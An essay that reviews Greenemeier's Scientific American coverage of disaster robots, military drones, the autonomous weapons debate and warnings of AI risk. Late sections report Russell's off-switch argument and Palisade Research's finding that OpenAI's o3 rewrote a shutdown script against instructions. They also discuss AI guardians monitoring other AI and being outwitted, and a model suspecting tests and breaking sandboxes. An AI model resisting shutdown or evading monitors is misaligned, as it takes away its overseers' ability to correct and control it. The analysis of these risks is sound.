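Greenemeier wrote that the competition was "aimed at building autonomous machines", but its robots depended heavily on people. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that no robot was fully autonomous or fully under remote control. An operator typically marked an object, such as a valve, in a camera image or laser scan. The robot then worked out the object's exact position and size, planned its movements and kept its balance, though the operator could correct a planned footstep. This division of labour suited the poor connection. A faster link worked in short bursts, but the only link that was always on carried 9,600 bits per second, so a one-megabyte photograph would have taken about 14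 minutes to send over it.

The operators were also the largest source of problems. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and his colleagues, who had competed themselves, looked for evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast and found none, though hurrying seems to have made the operators perform worse.

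Other failures occurred because the teams had prepared too narrowly. KAIST's robot had difficulty with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice. Three strong teams had software bugs that months of testing had not revealed. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, because each extra point of contact made the movement harder to plan. Most of the humanoids fell, and CHIMP, which had tracks as well as legs, was the only robot to get back up.

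Greenemeier had written that a "rescue bot" would retrieve fallen machines. In practice people often had to step in, which Atkeson and colleagues considered disqualifying for a disaster robot. They judged that none of the entrants could have coped with the real Fukushima site. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, had similarly warned reporters beforehand that the robots were "very far from fieldable systems", and Greenemeier quoted him.

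In 2026 legged robots can climb stairs, cross rubble and get up after a fall without help, but people still control robots remotely for the hardest nuclear work. Operators at Fukushima retrieved the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024. It weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

### Military robots and drones

Greenemeier's main article on armed robots was *The Drone Wars* (Scientific American, 2011). By then the US Army had more than 4,000 drones, up from 54 in October 2001. A pilot thousands of kilometres away used a joystick to control each aircraft that fired missiles, while a second person directed the cameras. For this reason, the Air Force's chief scientist, Mark Maybury, disliked the word "drone" and preferred "remotely piloted aircraft".

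Greenemeier did raise the question of lethal force in the article, mainly as a dispute about accuracy. He gave three counts of people killed by American drones in Pakistan, over slightly different periods. The US government said it had killed more than 2,000 militants and about 50 noncombatants, so about 2 percent of the dead were civilians. The *Long War Journal*, a website, counted 138 civilians and 2,080 militants, or about 6 percent civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London counted 385 civilians among 2,292 dead, or 17 percent. Greenemeier also cited Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, who argued that the strikes no longer did much to stop al Qaeda and were reducing support for the United States in Pakistan.

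At the end, Greenemeier reported that future drones would be "monitored but not necessarily piloted by humans" and that the military hoped for fleets that could coordinate themselves and strike together. The Air Force promised an override so that pilots could reassign or reroute them. He did not ask whether a person would still have to approve each target. An override does not guarantee that, because a strike can go ahead without anyone's approval unless the operator notices the mistake and acts in time, as the Uber operator in Tempe had to.

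The robots in Greenemeier's 2012 Scientific American article on animal-like machines, *Bots of Burden*, were unarmed, and the article does not mention weapons. RHex, a six-legged scout that soldiers could carry in a backpack, worked by remote control from up to 600 metres away. Sand Flea, a small wheeled scout that could jump nine metres high, drove like a remote-control car. The Army planned to test both in Afghanistan. Cheetah, the fastest legged robot of its time at nearly 30 kilometres an hour, ran on a laboratory treadmill with a boom to keep it in place, so it did not have to navigate. Greenemeier returned to Cheetah that July in *Is This Robo Cat the Future of Battlefield Recon?*, which also does not mention weapons but suggests that the robot might one day serve as a scout.

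That omission was reasonable for these prototypes, but armed legged robots followed. In 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a rifle mounted on its back. The next year Boston Dynamics, which made Cheetah, and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots.

Scientific American had also covered an earlier Boston Dynamics project, a robot to carry soldiers' supplies, in *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move*. According to the article, this planned successor to the company's BigDog was supposed to travel without a driver or preset coordinates. It would have had more autonomy than an armed Predator drone, which had a pilot, but it would have been unarmed. A robot that only finds its own way does not raise the controversy over autonomous weapons, which is about machines that choose whom to attack.

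The magazine's editors had addressed that controversy before Greenemeier wrote any of these articles. In 2010, they published an unsigned editorial, *Terminate the Terminators*, alongside a feature on military robots by the political scientist P. W. Singer. They thought nations could work out rules for remote-controlled robots. They were more worried about machines that left people with only a last-ditch veto, since these were "only a software upgrade away" from operating alone. They proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convene a summit to work toward a ban.

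### The 2015 open letter

The best-known appeal for a ban, a letter, came five years later, and Greenemeier seems to have written no article about it. His Scientific American archive for mid-2015 lists stories on rogue drones, hacked cars and the Fukushima robots, but no headline about the letter. The lists from then to May 2016, and from late 2016 to his last pieces in 2018, have none either. Oren Etzioni did name weapons as a real, present issue when Greenemeier interviewed him in 2016.

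Scientific American covered the letter in August 2015 with a guest essay, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by Peter Asaro. Asaro, a philosopher, had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and was already campaigning for a ban.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, helped organise it. By the following day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had also warned about AI more broadly. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the letter's purpose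 was to "help move the UN talks along".

The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people choose the targets, such as the ones Greenemeier described in 2011.

Its main argument was that if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The signatories believed the weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. Some would then reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought the weapons would be ideal for assassinations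 and for killing members of one ethnic group, and called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". In July 2017 Russia's Kalashnikov Group announced that it was developing a machine gun that would use a neural network to decide whether to shoot.

The signatories also had a professional motive, as they feared that autonomous weapons would cause a public backlash against AI in general. That April, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), Russell had told diplomats in Geneva that the prospect of such weapons was already damaging the field's reputation.

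They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This would still allow, for example, remotely piloted drones, military AI that does not kill, and defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. But the letter defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control", and even supporters of a ban disagree about the boundary. Prupis (2015) reported that Human Rights Watch described existing missile defences, such as Israel's Iron Dome, as prototypes of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, has said that a ban would not cover these defences.

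### The case against a ban

Critics of the proposed ban answered that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. The day after the letter's release, *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that machines do not suffer from the fatigue or combat stress that cloud soldiers' judgement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had developed this argument more fully. He reasoned that a frightened soldier may shoot first in self-defence, but a robot is expendable and can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban, so that research could show whether machines would do better than soldiers.

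Asaro doubted that they would. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to refrain from attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. He argued that even advanced AI did not understand situations well enough to make these judgements. If a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable, nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it did. He also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send fewer soldiers.

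Asaro's claim about what AI can understand is weaker now than in 2015, because recognition software has improved enormously. But judging a person's intentions in a combat zone is still much harder than recognising a rifle, and an enemy has good reason to deceive the software. His argument about responsibility does not depend on how capable the machine is, but it may be weaker than he thought, because a law could hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible for the result.

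Russell, Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark replied to the humanitarian argument in August 2015. They argued that critics could not assume both that trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would program their robots to obey those laws. Their argument does not depend on robots being clumsy, because Arkin's cautious robot would exist only if its owner wanted one. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it also exposes the ban's weak point, since the least scrupulous owners are the least likely to respect a treaty.

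The signatories answer with their arms-race argument that terrorists mostly use weapons that arms companies mass-produce, so a treaty that stopped the companies from mass-producing autonomous weapons would keep many of them from terrorists.

Verification is the harder problem. Russell described to GBH (2015) a weapon that needs a person's approval before it kills, "but if you flip the switch, it's in automatic mode". Someone inspecting the weapon could not tell which mode its owner would use in a war. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which the letter cites as successes, are mixed precedents. Inspectors can test a factory for banned chemicals, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

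Supporters of a ban have tried to avoid part of this difficulty by seeking to regulate how armies use weapons instead of outlawing a technology. In Intagliata's early 2019 podcast episode *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, Asaro explained that they wanted "a more general requirement" of meaningful human control over targeting. The episode also covered a poll in 26 countries in which 61 percent of adults opposed autonomous weapons, up from 56 percent two years before.

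The war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to draw the line. Both sides jam radio links, and both have used drones that can complete an attack alone after an operator has picked the target. Because a person picks the target, these drones arguably fall outside the letter's definition. But software that can follow a chosen truck is close to software that can find one, and jamming gives each army a strong reason to let drones find their own targets.

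### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, an unsigned editorial published after July 2018, blamed the United States, Russia and a few others for the lack of progress. American officials argued that early regulation could hold back valuable AI research and that US policy already kept people in control. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each target.

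In 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's members met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

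The 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Supporters could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of the states that object, but the treaty would not bind those states. The United States, Russia and China never joined the land mine treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left it.

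## Warnings that AI could threaten humanity

Hawking and Musk, who both signed the letter against autonomous weapons, had already warned that AI might endanger humanity. Hawking's warning appeared on 2 December 2014 in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The physicist, who had motor neurone disease, was answering a question about his new software for writing and speaking when he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He thought a machine able to match people would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

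Greenemeier wrote about the same software that week in Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*, but did not mention the warning. His post explains that Hawking wrote by twitching a cheek muscle to stop a cursor moving over a screen, and that his speed had fallen to about one word a minute. Intel engineers added a program that learned to predict his words, so he had to type only a fifth of the characters. Greenemeier may well have finished writing before the warning was public, since the post says the world would see the new system on "Tuesday", the day the BBC published its interview.

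The BBC also quoted Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Bill Gates expressed a similar concern in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*, he expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be a good thing, and to be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

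### The 2016 debate over AI's promise

On 9 March 2016, while AlphaGo was leading its match against Lee Sedol, four speakers in New York debated the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". A Scientific American blog post the next day, *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, gave most of its space to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who spoke for the motion. Lanier said that Lee was really playing against the 30 million human moves from which AlphaGo had learned. He said that Skype's automatic translation similarly depended on examples from millions of translators who did not know they were contributing.

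Lanier had helped to sell a computer vision company to Google and was not against the technology. His objection was partly economic. In his opening speech, published by Open to Debate, he argued that treating a program as a free-standing mind means pretending that the people whose work it depends on do not exist. Society then writes off their work as obsolete, he said, and creates unemployment that "doesn't need to happen". His debate partner, Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur and critic of the industry, also worried about jobs.

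James Hughes, a sociologist, and Martine Rothblatt, who ran a biotechnology company, opposed the motion. They argued that new technology had kept improving human life and that AI would continue to do so by freeing people from frailty and drudgery. Rothblatt expected computers to replicate the human mind. All four speakers agreed that films about murderous cyborgs did the field a disservice.

Vice reported that before the debate, 30 percent of the audience supported the motion, 41 percent opposed it and 29 percent were undecided. Afterwards the figures were 59, 30 and 11 percent. The side that gained more won, so Lanier and Keen clearly won, but the result is poor evidence of what people thought about AI. According to an account on the website of IEET, Hughes's own institute, the double negative in voting for "Don't Trust" had confused people. Of the 144 people who voted online, 60 percent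 opposed the motion.

AlphaGo Zero proved Lanier wrong about Go 19 months later, but his point still holds for language models, which are trained on people's writing. Some of those people now want payment. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. However, the settlement concerned pirated copies of their books, and the judge had ruled that training on books was lawful.

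### Etzioni's argument

Greenemeier covered these fears most fully in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, his October 2016 interview with Oren Etzioni. Etzioni also started from AlphaGo's 30 million positions, but he used them to show how limited the technology was.

He was talking about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He called it unbeatable at finding patterns when it has enough computing power and labelled data, such as scans that doctors have marked as showing a tumour or not. But a student preparing for an exam cannot study 30 million earlier exams marked "successful" or "not successful". People also learn from books, advice and conversation, and no program in 2016 could read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can. Deep learning had therefore produced only narrow AI, which he called "narrow savants".

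He then argued that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. He said that Hawking, Musk and Gates always qualified their warnings of catastrophe with an "eventually" or a "could", and that the public missed the qualifier. He agreed that AI might doom humanity over a thousand years or the indefinite future, but he did not want that discussion to distract people from what he saw as the real issues, which were jobs, weapons and discrimination, for example in decisions about loans.

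Etzioni's point about qualifiers is only partly right. Hawking did say "could", but that word means something might happen, not that it is far off. Gates gave a time of a few decades, not a thousand years. Musk's phrase in the BBC report had no qualifier. Etzioni was also inconsistent about timing, since later in the interview he said the existential risks were "decades away if not centuries away".

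### The science test

Etzioni's best evidence was a competition his own institute had run. It offered a $50,000 first prize for software that could answer multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. He told Greenemeier that more than 780 teams had tried and none had scored above 60 percent.

Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* that 780 teams took part, of which only 170 submitted a final program. Guessing at random would have scored 25 percent, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 percent. The winner, Chaim Linhart of Israel, scored 59.31 percent. His program searched textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia for text that matched the question and each possible answer. He estimated that searching alone could score 55 percent. The rest of his score came from clues in the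 form of the question, such as the length of the answers.

Etzioni explained the weakness of such methods with a question about which object conducts electricity best, a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat. A program with no information about metals can choose the bat because "iron" and "electricity" often appear in the same documents. All three prizewinners thought a program would have to reason with scientific knowledge to reach 80 percent.

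AI passed the test within three years. In September 2019, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that their institute's program, Aristo, had scored 91.6 percent on eighth-grade questions and more than 83 percent on questions for the final year of high school. The questions came from New York's state exams, not from the prize. Aristo combined eight methods of answering, but language models accounted for most of its performance. Its builders took models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on reading exercises and several thousand science questions.

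That result undermines the first step of Etzioni's argument. He was right that nobody could collect 30 million marked exams, but deep learning turned out not to need them, because a network could learn most of what it needed from unlabelled text.

Aristo might still have been exploiting clues, as Linhart's program did. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a version that saw only the answers. It scored 38 percent, so most of Aristo's success depended on the question. When they added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the program, Aristo's scores fell by about 10 percent. They did not suggest that Aristo answered questions the way a person would. They had also left out all questions that had diagrams or required written answers, which left only about a quarter of a typical eighth-grade exam. Chatbots in 2026 can also read the diagrams and write the explanations.

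### The survey of AI experts

When Greenemeier asked about the 25 years, Etzioni cited his own survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers. He said he had asked them when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", but he had actually asked them a different question.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent his survey to 193 fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied. Its only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", defined in the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

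| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Superintelligence requires much more than human-level AI. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 15 years and superintelligence in 30 would have answered "more than 25 years", so the survey cannot show that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. Etzioni also left out the six fellows who expected superintelligence in less than 25 years.

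Etzioni had first published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered him in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

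Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that a danger can be distant and still serious. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among the unworried because he considered anything that far off "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close, because he thought that making it safe would take a long time.

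Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show, though their own evidence was thin, since only 29 of Bostrom's 100 researchers had replied. Russell later overstated Etzioni's survey too. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he cited it to support the claim that most experts expected human-level AI this century, but an answer of "more than 25 years" could also mean a later century. Etzioni replied graciously to the two men. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he said that "time will tell", but he did not address their argument about distant risks.

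Ten of the 25 years in Etzioni's forecast have passed. He told Greenemeier that the hallmark of human intelligence was its variety, the ability to "both play Go and cross the street and make a decent omelet". No single system in 2026 can do all three as dependably as an ordinary adult, so by that standard his forecast still holds.

Etzioni's forecast of "at least 25 years" looks much weaker for work done at a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put this at up to 27 hours for public models, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026,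 after mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years. For Etzioni's forecast to hold, progress on the remaining mental tasks would have to take until 2041, which seems unlikely at this rate.

### Malice and badly chosen goals

Most of the researchers who worried about AI feared that a capable machine would pursue the wrong goal, with no ill will toward anyone. In the interview, however, Greenemeier asked Etzioni why so many respected scientists warned "that AI is out to get us", and Etzioni replied by talking about "AI turning evil". The interview's headline is also a reply to the idea of malicious AI, which Musk had encouraged in 2014 by comparing work on AI to summoning a demon.

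Scientific American had published this argument four months earlier in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where Russell called the idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". He worried that AI might become extremely good at achieving "something other than what we really want". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had likewise said that humanity might be wiped out as a side effect, not because a machine became conscious and wanted it. Russell made the same point in positive terms in the open letter on AI research that he drafted in January 2015: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) reported that thousands of people had signed the letter, including leading researchers at Google and Facebook.

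Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no instinct for survival, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

As a remedy, Russell proposed building machines that try to satisfy human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn them by watching what people choose. Suppose such a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the owner 10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case is true and stops the bad plan, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The uncertain robot therefore does better by letting its owner turn it off. This advantage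 disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. Russell acknowledged that people are irrational and weak-willed, which makes their values hard to learn from their behaviour.

The coffee robot was hypothetical in 2016. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models math problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the script so that it could finish, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. It probably did so because its training had rewarded it for getting past obstacles. The experiment does not show that o3 valued its own existence, but Russell's argument does not require a machine to value its existence.

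Others were sceptical of these warnings. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought human-level AI so difficult that superintelligence was not worth worrying about for the foreseeable future, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal told the magazine that his field was worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". Russell had asked whether researchers could prove that their systems would never overwrite the goals that people had set. According to slides from an autumn 2016 course at the University of Washington, where Etzioni had been a professor, this was the wrong question, because an AI was very unlikely to "wake up and decide to kill us", while a bad person was virtually certain to tell one to do so.

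The second half of that answer is a good reason to worry about misuse, but the first half addresses the danger shown in films rather than the one Russell described. A better reply is that companies have a strong commercial reason to get an AI's goals right. Russell himself granted this, remarking that one household robot that cooked the family cat could put the whole industry out of business. This argument holds for mistakes that customers notice early and the maker can still correct, but Dafoe and Russell were concerned about mistakes that nobody could reverse.

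### AI guardians

The Washington slides included a proposal, credited to Etzioni, that the best defence against a bad AI would be a good one. He called such systems "AI guardians" and gave Greenemeier the example of a bank. A program that decides on loans may not use race as a variable, but it can find that some postcodes predict repayment. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, the postcode stands in for race, and the program discriminates without anyone telling it to. Etzioni thought a person would find this very hard to detect, so he wanted a second AI system to watch the first.

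He had set out the proposal more fully with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016). They gave three reasons why people could not do all the monitoring themselves: AI systems keep learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, their workings are opaque, and they make many decisions without asking anyone. The two men described several kinds of guardian. An auditor might check a hospital program's treatment decisions, for example, while a monitor would travel in a self-driving car to make sure it did not learn to speed by copying other drivers.

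They argued that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it watches, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a breaker measures only the current, which cannot deceive it. A guardian would have to judge whether complicated behaviour is legal or ethical, and a capable system might learn to behave in ways that the guardian misses. They recognised that a guardian must not be "outwitted", and they wanted people to keep the final say, with an off switch for guardians as well. Etzioni told Greenemeier that the idea was still "very much a vision". AI companies now routinely use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

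### Expert opinion on extinction in 2026

Researchers still disagree about extinction, and their answers depend on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and the median answer was 5 percent. A later survey asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and Karanam, of University College London, describes their replies as "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

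LeCun still puts the risk near zero. Bengio, who once complained of fear-mongering, has changed his mind completely. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies building the most capable systems.

Some of those staff speak about extinction more bluntly than Hawking did. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for calculating such a number.

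Hubinger also considered current models low-risk. The two opinions are consistent if most of the danger comes from systems that companies have not built yet. Gates expected roughly this in 2015, though Hubinger's timescale is much shorter. In November, Anthropic similarly rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. But Help Net Security (November 2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, compared with other recent Claude models, this one more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.
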